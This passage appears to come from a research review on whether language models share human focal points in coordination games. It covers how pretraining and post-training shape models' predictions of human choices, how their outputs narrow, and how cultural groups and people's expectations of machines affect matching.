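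Their agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing. When the partner moves, the agent multiplies each probability by how likely that move would be given that job, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 80% to the partner fetching onions and 20% to it fetching plates. The partner then takes a step that has a 10% chance if it is fetching onions and a 70% chance if plates. The new weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for onions and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for plates, so the probability of plates rises to 64% after rescaling.

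The agent also checks whether the move was unlikely under its earlier belief. If it was, and the belief had been stable and fairly confident, the agent stops what it is doing and prompts the language model for a new plan. Otherwise it carries on.

Goel and colleagues tested this in two kitchens with unfamiliar partners, apparently all programs. The method reduced the belief–action gap. Agents that replanned at fixed intervals or after certain events could earn about as much, but they replanned more than 100 times per game, roughly 100 times as often as agents using the method. Like the predict-first prompt for GPT-4, the method works by connecting what the agent believes about its partner to what it does next.

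### GPT-6.1 with partners that adapt

Biswas and colleagues ran ProAgent with GPT-6.1 in their kitchen game with several recipes. The model played five games in a row with each partner and received a summary of the earlier games. The partners were again programs, and the players did not talk. With partners that always made the same recipe, GPT-6.1 completed a dish every time.

GPT-6.1 also did well with partners that could make all three recipes and had learned to wait and see which one the other cook started, succeeding in 89% of games. It could choose any recipe and let the partner follow, the same division of roles that guarantees a match in the coin game. It could do this without predicting which recipe the partner, or a person, would find most obvious.

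The task was much harder when the six recipes were split into three pairs, each partner could make only one pair, and GPT-6.1 had to find out which. It learned slowly, succeeding in 16% of first games and 46% of fifth games, with an average of 33% over all five. If the two cooks always finished a dish they could both make, a cook who tried a new pair after each failure and kept to any pair that worked would succeed in a third of first games, two thirds of second games and all later ones, or 80% on average.

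The agent that Biswas and colleagues trained for this task came close to that figure, with 77%. They had trained it with partners that adapt, and it learned to test them without being programmed to do so. It would pick up one ingredient, hold it and watch how the partner reacted. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time.

Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with an agent trained by their method and with one trained by an earlier method called PACE. The people could not talk to either agent. They completed a dish in 80% of games with the new agent and 52% with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five games of a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE, so people and a program can learn to coordinate without talking.

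That test did not include GPT-6.1. Its 89% success rate with adaptive programs might carry over to people who also wait to see what their partner starts. If a person starts on a favourite recipe right away, GPT-6.1 would have to detect that choice and follow it.

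## Does the likeness come from pretraining, and what does later training do to it?

Nearly all the language models in the experiments on focal points had gone through post-training, so their answers can't show how much they learned from human text alone. Comparisons with base models, which have only learned to predict text, suggest that pretraining supplies much of the likeness and that later training removes some of it. But post-trained models predict people better than base models do in games that people play only once, and people play Schelling's problems only once. None of these comparisons used a pure coordination game.

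### The comparison that could tell

A researcher could test this by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same matching questions and comparing both sets of answers with people's. If the base model's most common answer was usually people's most common answer too, the likeness would come from pretraining. If only the post-trained version's answers matched people's, later training must have contributed to the likeness. If only the base model's did, later training would have moved the model away from human focal points.

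Base models are awkward to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, avoided this problem by ending each prompt partway through a data record, where the next word should be the decision. When they ended the prompt with "Answer:" instead, the probability that base models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. Researchers also need access to the base version, which limits them to open-weight models.

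### Predicting people's choices in games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, and repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The decisions in the repeated games came from the 195 people in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

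For each decision, the researchers gave the model the game's history and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, without having it write anything. A model's score was the correlation between these probabilities and people's choices. The table counts the pairs in which each version scored higher. It leaves out pairs in which neither version predicted people's choices well, or in which at least one version gave too little probability to valid decisions. The last two rows come from separate tests without repeated play.

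| Choices to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain their lead in the first four rows. Asking the models to predict what a participant had decided also made no difference.

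Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models did in all 12 types of one-shot game that Shapira and colleagues tested. One was the stag hunt, in which both players gain most by taking a risk together but either can play safe alone. In the longer bargaining games, post-trained models also predicted people's first decisions better in 61 of 93 pairs, but from the second round on, base models did better in 82 of 86.

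Shapira and colleagues explain both results by a shift in post-trained models' predictions towards what game theory or a human rater would recommend. People follow such recommendations fairly closely in simple games with no history, and less closely once they have someone to reward or punish. In the one-shot games, the equilibrium prediction had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, 0.41 with post-trained models' predictions, and 0.28 with base models' predictions.

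It is unclear which result applies to focal points. Players face a focal-point problem without any history, which should favour the post-trained model. But game theory gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, so moving closer to theory doesn't help a model choose between them. Shapira and colleagues also swapped the labels in the one-shot games to cancel out any preference for a position. This suited their purpose, but people use labels to solve Schelling's problems. The Battle of the Sexes does reward matching, but they combined its results with those for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

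Correlation also differs from the match rate. Suppose a model gives heads a 30% chance in a situation where 60% of people choose it, and a 40% chance in another where 80% do. The correlation is perfect because the model's probability for heads rises with the share of people who choose it, but the model favours tails both times.

### A wider range of experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison.

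The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues average over many kinds of experiment and do not report results for coordination games separately.

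This way of scoring penalises confidence, even though confidence can be an advantage in a partner. In the earlier toy case, 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 95% predicts people's individual choices worse than one that gives it 60%, but it would match people 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model.

Binz and colleagues tested whether post-training only made models more confident in the same answers. If so, a model's most likely response should be right at least as often as before. It was right less often, so post-training must also have changed the most likely response of some models. This change matters more for coordination than the loss in probability does, because a partner that always gives its most likely response matches exactly the people who choose the same one.

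### How training on preferences narrows answers

Many developers train a model to produce replies that score highly with a reward model, which learns from people's judgements of which replies are better. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal result of this training as

π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the original probability of reply *x*, *r*(*x*) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each reply's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A modest difference in reward can therefore make one reply dominate.

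In the toy case, suppose the base model has learned exactly how people's answers split, and the reward multiplies the preferred answer's weight by six.

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Match rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| After training that prefers A | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| After training that prefers B | 20% | 80% | 44% |

Both trained models are more consistent than the base model, but only one matches people more often. Narrowing a model's answers raises the match rate when the model settles on the most common human answer and lowers it when it settles on another. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment shows both cases. Nearly all the models named the rose, as people did, but nearly all named Toyota, while people most often named Ford.

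A narrow favourite is also easier to displace than a strong one. In the toy case, any factor above 1.5 in favour of B makes B the model's favourite. If the base model answered heads 87% of the time, as Mehta and colleagues' students did when trying to match, tails would need a factor of nearly seven to overtake it.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tests the hypothesis that preference data is biased towards typical replies and that models pick up this bias. That bias could help with focal points, because the typical flower or food is often the one a partner will name. But a rater who compares two replies isn't trying to match anybody, so the reward won't necessarily favour the answer people would coordinate on.

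### Where the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through several kinds of later training. At each stage they sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The 15 tasks included summaries, stories, mathematics and code, but no coordination game.

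Two of the lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. Each model first imitated example replies, then learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally received rewards for correct answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | Example replies | Better and worse pairs | Rewards for correct answers | Variety left |
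|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | – | 93% |

Models that skipped the first two stages kept most of their variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow answers much. The choice of example replies seems to matter a lot. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after this first stage. It then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and recovered some of the lost variety.

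Part of the loss of variety was deliberate, since it came from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one set of programming problems, just 38% of the loss remained. When a model is asked to name a city, there are no wrong answers to remove, so narrowing favours some cities over others.

Learning from other models could also explain why models agree with one another on answers people seldom give. If a teacher model nearly always names Toyota, its students will probably do so too, regardless of the human text in their pretraining.

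### Random numbers and hiding places

Narrowing is easiest to see in tasks that call for unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers each from the base model and four post-trained versions, in two sizes. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 7. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time.

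People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so the base model had probably picked up a weak human habit that post-training then exaggerated. But those people weren't trying to match anyone. When the students in Mehta and colleagues' study tried to match each other, their most common answer was 1, so a model whose answers have narrowed to 7 would be a worse partner for them than one that always says 1.

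West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities for each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. In about 14% of rounds, the program would find a player who hid at random. It found the 70-billion-parameter base model in 24.5% of rounds and Meta's post-trained version in 69%.

If the two players' goal had been to meet instead, these figures would be success rates, and the post-trained model would be by far the easier one to find. But the program succeeded because it had information about the model's habits. A person new to the model would find it more easily only if the place it chose most often was also the one that people find obvious, which this test couldn't show because no people took part.

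### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models often narrow toward similar replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and they report detailed results for 25 of the models. They sampled 50 replies per request from each model and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

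In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They do not establish why the answers are similar, but suggest that developers may share data or train on text from other models.

The similarity scores probably exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

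Schaeffer and colleagues also found one dominant metaphor in replies where Jiang and colleagues had found two. The river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 replies from 43 models, and weaving in only 3.3%. Two of these replies chosen at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time. That would be a high rate of coordination if the models had been trying to match. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so the results don't show whether a person would have said the same.

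The two groups of critics disagree about whether users can undo the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not bring the variety back, and they conclude that the narrowing happens during training and can't be fixed only by changes made when the model answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made replies more varied.

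Both can be right, since a prompt may bring out less likely answers that removing the reasoning does not. For coordination, it would be useful to change the models' most common answer, which doesn't require more varied answers. Aharon and colleagues did this on one question by asking models what a person from Nottingham would like, and nearly all the answers became Saturday night.

### Comparing sizes and developers

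If focal points come from pretraining, we might expect larger models to have learned more of them. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to seven Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 13 Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. But they base their conclusions about size mainly on the Bargaining Table, where GPT-oss-120B was a better partner than GPT-oss-20B. Across five prompts, the smaller model's human partners averaged between 9.6 and 26.4 points, and the larger model's averaged between 30.2 and 33.3.

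One of these prompts told the model to anticipate the other player and claim discs that player was unlikely to want. With this prompt, the larger model earned 28.4 points and the smaller one 24.3. Aharon and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model predicted its partner better.

These comparisons can show that something associated with model size helps, but not that it is pretraining. The Llama and Qwen models were all instruction-tuned, and a larger model can learn more from post-training as well as from pretraining. A higher NCI on the city questions also wouldn't show that large models had learned human focal points, because the index measures only how often models agree with one another.

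Testing base and post-trained versions at every size would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In Shapira and colleagues' repeated games, the base models' advantage grew with size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. Larger models may therefore learn more about people in pretraining and lose more of it afterwards.

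Differences between developers offer another clue. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed sharply from one generation to the next.

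Affonso suggests that the models' coordination results are similar because of what they all learned in pretraining, while each developer's later training shapes cooperation. The figures fit this explanation, but the study included no base models, and the similarity could also come from developers teaching coordination in similar ways.

### Reasoning, option order and remembered experiments

Two results are evidence against the idea that models choose as people do by reasoning strategically when they get the question, rather than from learned human habits. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, and Shapira and colleagues' base models predicted people well without writing any reasoning.

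Models that reason can also fail to adapt as people do. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), people and six models played rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after losing and switched to a weaker one after winning. Against it, on average, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, though Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did slightly better than Claude 3.5.

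Option order is easier to rule out because the list can be shuffled separately for each player. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of "accept" and "reject" did not remove the base models' lead.

Remembered experiments are a harder problem. A model that says Grand Central because it has read about Schelling's results has learned a human focal point from text, but it might fail to find one when the question is new.

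In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models play well-known games by retrieving solutions from their training text. In his account, a person's choice is the textbook solution plus a correction that arises because people can't calculate everything, while a model produces only the textbook solution. Among other tests of this, he proposes rewording games to see whether the models' choices change.

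The argument fits games with one textbook solution better than focal points. Heads-or-tails has two equally good equilibria, so a model that retrieved only the theory would have no reason to prefer heads. Written records of what people chose could provide a reason, so memory could make a model look *more* human here. Teo also holds that learning to predict the next word can't produce the human correction. Base models are trained almost entirely on that task, yet in repeated games they predict people's departures from theory better than post-trained models do.

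Rewording the questions alone would not settle the matter for focal points, because new wording can change what stands out to people as well. Entirely new questions would be a better test. Only some of the questions in Ballestero and colleagues' survey were new, and several had already appeared in Mehta and colleagues' study. However, the models did not consistently give that study's answers.

### Training on people's choices

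Further training on human data can improve a language model's predictions of people's choices, which suggests that pretraining had not already taught it all it could learn about them. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in many of the same experiments. On tasks it had not trained on, Centaur predicted people's responses better by 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10). This gain is larger than the average loss from instruction training, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

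Teo cites a similar 2025 result by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on responses from past social science experiments. The fine-tuned model's answers were 36% closer to the distribution of human responses than the base model's, and it also did better than GPT-4o. Post-training can therefore make a model more like people if it trains the model on human behaviour.

Training a model to write what people prefer to read is different from training it to write as people do. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares several ways of making a model's replies more like human ones. The instruction-tuned models wrote longer and less varied replies than people. Training them directly on people's replies brought both length and variety closer to human levels in all four evaluations. Giving the model a persona, or training it to prefer human replies to its own, had smaller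 or less consistent effects.

None of these fine-tuned models has played a pure coordination game against human answers, and their gains have two possible explanations. Human data may teach a model things it could not learn from ordinary text, such as how people react to a particular kind of task. Or it may mainly bring out what the base model already knew, by making clear that the text to continue is a participant's response. The second explanation would be more likely if training on a few hundred answers to some matching questions greatly improved a model's match rate on unrelated ones, because so little data could hardly teach it what people name in every other category.

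This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the whole range of human answers. To match people as often as possible, the model would still have to always give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

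## Which people do the models resemble, and do people play the same way with a machine?

A human prior helps a model only if it describes the person the model is playing with. Focal points differ between groups of people, and a person may also choose differently if she knows her partner is a machine. In one matching game, 69% of people picked Earth from a list of five planets when their partner was a person. When ChatGPT was choosing for that partner, 60% picked Earth, so it was still the best answer for a model to give.

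### Different groups, different focal points

In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), who also ran the Bargaining Table study, had 93 students in Israel and 95 in China play a pure coordination game. Each board shows circles and two squares. The players assign every circle to a square, and a pair scores a point only if both make exactly the same assignments. The two players in each pair came from the same university.

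Averaged over ten boards, the Israeli and Chinese students each matched 52% of the time, but they did well on different boards. On one symmetrical board, where chance was about 50%, the Israeli students matched 74% of the time and the Chinese students 49%. With two possible answers, these rates mean about 85% of the Israelis chose the same square, while the Chinese students split almost evenly. A partner that had learned the Israeli favourite would match about 85% of the Israelis but only half of the Chinese students. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis treat the right-hand side as a focal point when nothing else separates the options.

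The groups also tended to use different rules. Among the Chinese students, 47% mainly assigned circles to the nearest square, and 36% mainly tried to give both squares the same number. The corresponding figures for the Israelis were 40% and 47%. Mizrahi and colleagues link the results to the difference between collectivist and individualist societies, but one university in each country is weak evidence for that explanation. They also report reliable differences on nine of the ten boards. Their test treats each student's match rate as a separate observation, but each rate depends on everyone else's answers, so the small differences are less convincing than the large ones.

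People may not realise that another group plays differently. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Each player chose one of three divisions: 30 cents each, 50 cents for one player and 20 for the other, or the reverse. They were paid only if they both chose the same one. Most chose the equal division, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did, sometimes taking the smaller share.

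Taking the smaller share can be sensible. Suppose a player thinks her partner will choose either the equal division, which gives each of them 30 cents, or the one that gives the partner 50 cents and her 20. If she thinks the partner is more than 60% likely to choose the unequal division, she earns more on average by choosing it too. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the study, Indian players could usually predict other Indians' unequal choices but wrongly expected the same of Americans. Americans likewise expected Indians to play as Americans did. The divisions pay differently, so this is not a pure coordination game, but each group misjudged what the other would find natural.

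In other experiments, people do adjust to a foreign partner, though not always in the same direction. In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) study a game with a risky option that pays both players well if both choose it. Americans, particularly women, chose it more often with a Chinese partner than with an American one, while Chinese men chose it less often with an American partner than with a Chinese one.

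Nationality can also be too broad a category for predicting how someone will play. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. High-caste men coordinated far less efficiently than low-caste men, apparently because they were more likely to take a loss caused by the other player as an insult. A model given only its partner's nationality would miss this difference, which matters most after a first attempt to coordinate has failed.

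### Whose answers do the models give?

The open-question experiment gives only a partial answer. When trying to match, the models most often chose the same colour as the Americans but the same number as Mehta and colleagues' British students.

Ballestero and colleagues recruited only people in the United States because they thought culture might be crucial for coordination, so their results can't show whether the models would have matched people in other countries more often. But the changes in the models' answers suggest a shift toward answers better suited to an international audience. When asked only to name an athlete, the models chose the American basketball player LeBron James 68% of the time and the Argentine footballer Lionel Messi 14% of the time. When they had to match, they chose James 37% of the time and Messi 34%.

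This change made the models slightly worse partners for Americans. By the same estimate as before, their choices of athlete would have matched those of Americans trying to coordinate about 15% of the time when the models had no reason to match, and 12% when they were trying to. A similar change helped with cities. The models mostly named Tokyo and Paris when they had no reason to match, and shifted towards Paris and New York when they did. Americans often named both Paris and New York, so the estimated match rate rose from 9% to 26%.

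### One model with many priors

A model trained on writing from many groups may have learned several sets of focal points, as Andreas's small network did with its three types of author, but it then needs information about which set applies.

The colour question shows how much it can help a model to know which group its partner comes from. Of the Americans who were trying to match, 60% said blue, while 59% of Mehta and colleagues' students said red. A model that always says blue matches 60% of the Americans but at most 41% of the students. If it knew its partner's group, it could match about 60% of either. Learning more about each group would not raise these figures, since the model would already know both groups' most common answers.

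A weak clue about a partner's background may not be enough to change the model's answer. Suppose 80% of one group choose A, 80% of another choose B, and the model initially assigns a 90% probability to its partner being from the first group because most of its training text came from there. The partner's message then includes a spelling that is four times as common in the second group. The odds that the partner belongs to the second group rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Choosing A is still better, with a match rate of about 61%. A direct statement of where the partner comes from could be enough to change the answer to B.

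The starting belief of 90% is also questionable, because how much a group has written is a poor guide to how often its members will use the model.

The language of the prompt is another clue, but it can't separate groups that share a language. The American and British students both answered in English, and an Indian player might write in English too. When groups use different languages, translation can change the focal point, as it did for the rule that picks the cat in English and the dog in German. A model that answers differently in German than in English may have inferred a German partner, or it may only have applied the same rule to different words.

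Aharon and colleagues' Nottingham prompt, which stated the partner's home, moved models to the human favourite on some questions but not others. A cleaner test would ask the same question in two languages, with and without the partner's country, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers with those of people from each country.

Naming a country may also lead a model to produce a stereotype. Aharon and colleagues note that language models' outputs can be culturally inconsistent and reinforce stereotypes, citing a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues among other work. Stereotypes aren't always wrong here, since compatriots may use them to coordinate. But an outsider's idea of what is typical of a place can differ from what its residents expect one another to choose.

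### What people expect of a machine

A model that perfectly predicts how a group's members coordinate with one another may still mispredict how they will play with a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with a game related to Keynes's newspaper contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should therefore choose a number well below 50, and one who expects others to reason this way should go lower still. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

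The 72 students in the experiment played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, with a prize of £3 for the winner. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Three students chose 0 against people, and 11 chose it against the models. Of those 11, six wrote that they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

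In fact, both models chose 50, but the students' mistaken beliefs did them no harm in this game. If a student chooses *x* and both models choose 50, the target is 2(100 + *x*)/9, and any *x* below 50 is closer to the target than 50 is. A student who chose 0, for example, faced a target of about 22 and won, but the same mistake would have lost her the prize in a matching game.

Part of the difference may come from practice, because all the students played against people first. In one of the four sessions, this game was also the first they had seen. Leaving out that session reduces the gap between the averages from 6 points to 4.1. The remaining 4.1-point gap could be due to chance, though students still chose zero about three times as often against the models. The instructions also described the language models as "advanced", which may have led students to expect more sophisticated play.

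The models in this experiment were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models played such guessing games in a more sophisticated way than people had. So an expectation that was wrong about one generation of models can become more accurate for another, and a person who learned from the older models might misjudge the newer ones.

People's expectations also affect how they play repeated games. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners described as a person, a rule-based program or a language model, and they behaved differently depending on the description.

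### Matching planets with ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, included a matching game in an online experiment with 2,905 people. Two players each chose Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars or Saturn, and each earned five units if their choices matched and two if they did not. In some conditions, participants gave one answer in case their human partner made the decision and one in case ChatGPT made it for the partner. The partner received the payoff either way.

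Earth was the most common choice in both cases, but its share fell from 69% when participants played with a person to 60% when they played with ChatGPT. In the smaller group used for the main planned test, it fell from 64% to 57%. Asking each participant for two answers may have exaggerated the difference, since it could suggest that the answers should differ.

The fall was large enough to lower payoffs noticeably. If the people who didn't choose Earth had spread evenly over the other planets, two people would match about 50% of the time when both expected a human partner and 40% when both expected ChatGPT. Their average payoff would fall from about 3.5 units to 3.2, or 9%, close to the 8.7% loss that Dvorak and colleagues calculated. Their calculation paired people's answers with one another, not with ChatGPT's, so it measures how much less predictable people became rather than how often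 they matched the model.

The experiment also hints that people's ideas about how machines choose were wrong. Another 647 people saw pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and earned a bonus for identifying ChatGPT's. They did worse than chance for the planets. People with no idea how ChatGPT would choose should have been right half the time, so many of these raters probably shared a mistaken idea.

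Across all five games in the experiment, people's choices with ChatGPT left players worse off than their choices with a person, and having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce the loss. However, the experiment used an early 2023 version, and people have had much more time to learn about chatbots since then.

When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, they chose much as they did with a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Participants in Akata and colleagues' experiment, who knew only that their partner might be an artificial agent, may therefore have treated GPT-4 much as they would have treated a person. People who know they are playing with a machine might behave differently.

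### When both sides adjust

When a person and a model each make a reasonable adjustment to the other, they can fail to match even though either adjustment alone would have worked. Suppose an American and a language model have to name the same positive number. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the most common answer was 2 among people and 1 among models. The American expects a machine to start from the beginning, so she says 1. The model has learned that Americans favour 2, so it says 2.

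| | Model keeps its usual answer (1) | Model moves to the human answer (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps her usual answer (2)** | miss | match |
| **Person moves to the machine answer (1)** | match | miss |

The players fail to match because each correctly predicts what the other would normally say and switches to it. As after a mismatch in a repeated game, exactly one player has to change, but here they have only one try. Dvorak and colleagues' experiment had some of the same conditions. People picked Earth less often when ChatGPT was choosing, while the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be a person.

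In practice, the two adjustments are not equally promising. A model can learn a great deal about people's usual answers from text, but a person may have only a vague idea of a model's. Let *s* be the chance that the person abandons her usual answer for what she thinks a machine would say, *t* the chance that the model moves to the human answer, and *c* the chance that her guess about the machine is right. If the model knows her usual answer, they match with probability

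(1 − *s*)*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)*c*.

Suppose the person abandons the human answer with probability *s* and, when she does, guesses the machine's answer correctly with probability *c*. A model that always switches to the human answer succeeds with probability 1 − *s*, and one that always keeps its own answer succeeds with probability *sc*. Switching is better whenever *s* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% if she always guesses correctly and 80% if she is right only a quarter of the time.

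In the planet game, 60% of the people who knew that ChatGPT was choosing picked Earth. A model that always chose Earth would have matched that 60%, while one that always chose any other planet would have matched at most 40%. A model would therefore have done worse if it had avoided Earth because it expected people playing with a machine to avoid it.

It is unclear how often models make this adjustment, because Ballestero and colleagues' test with a human partner measured only how often copies of a model agreed.

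People who think an AI can predict them have a reason to stay with their usual answer in a matching game, because they may expect the AI to choose it too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) studied this belief in a different game, where participants could take two boxes or give up a guaranteed reward by taking only one. They saw an AI, but not a random generator, as able to predict their choice, and AI prediction made them more likely to give up the reward. Experience may weaken the belief, since participants became less likely to take only one box over repeated rounds if the AI kept predicting that they would take both.

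A short conversation could also settle who adjusts. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI. They cooperated about 85% of the time when they could talk with it before every round. The rate was less than one percentage point lower when they could talk only before the first round. That game rewards cooperation, not matching labels, but the result suggests that one exchange at the start can be nearly as useful as many. When people can't talk with the model, the instructions could tell them that it will try to give the answer most people would give, so they have no reason to guess what a machine would answer.
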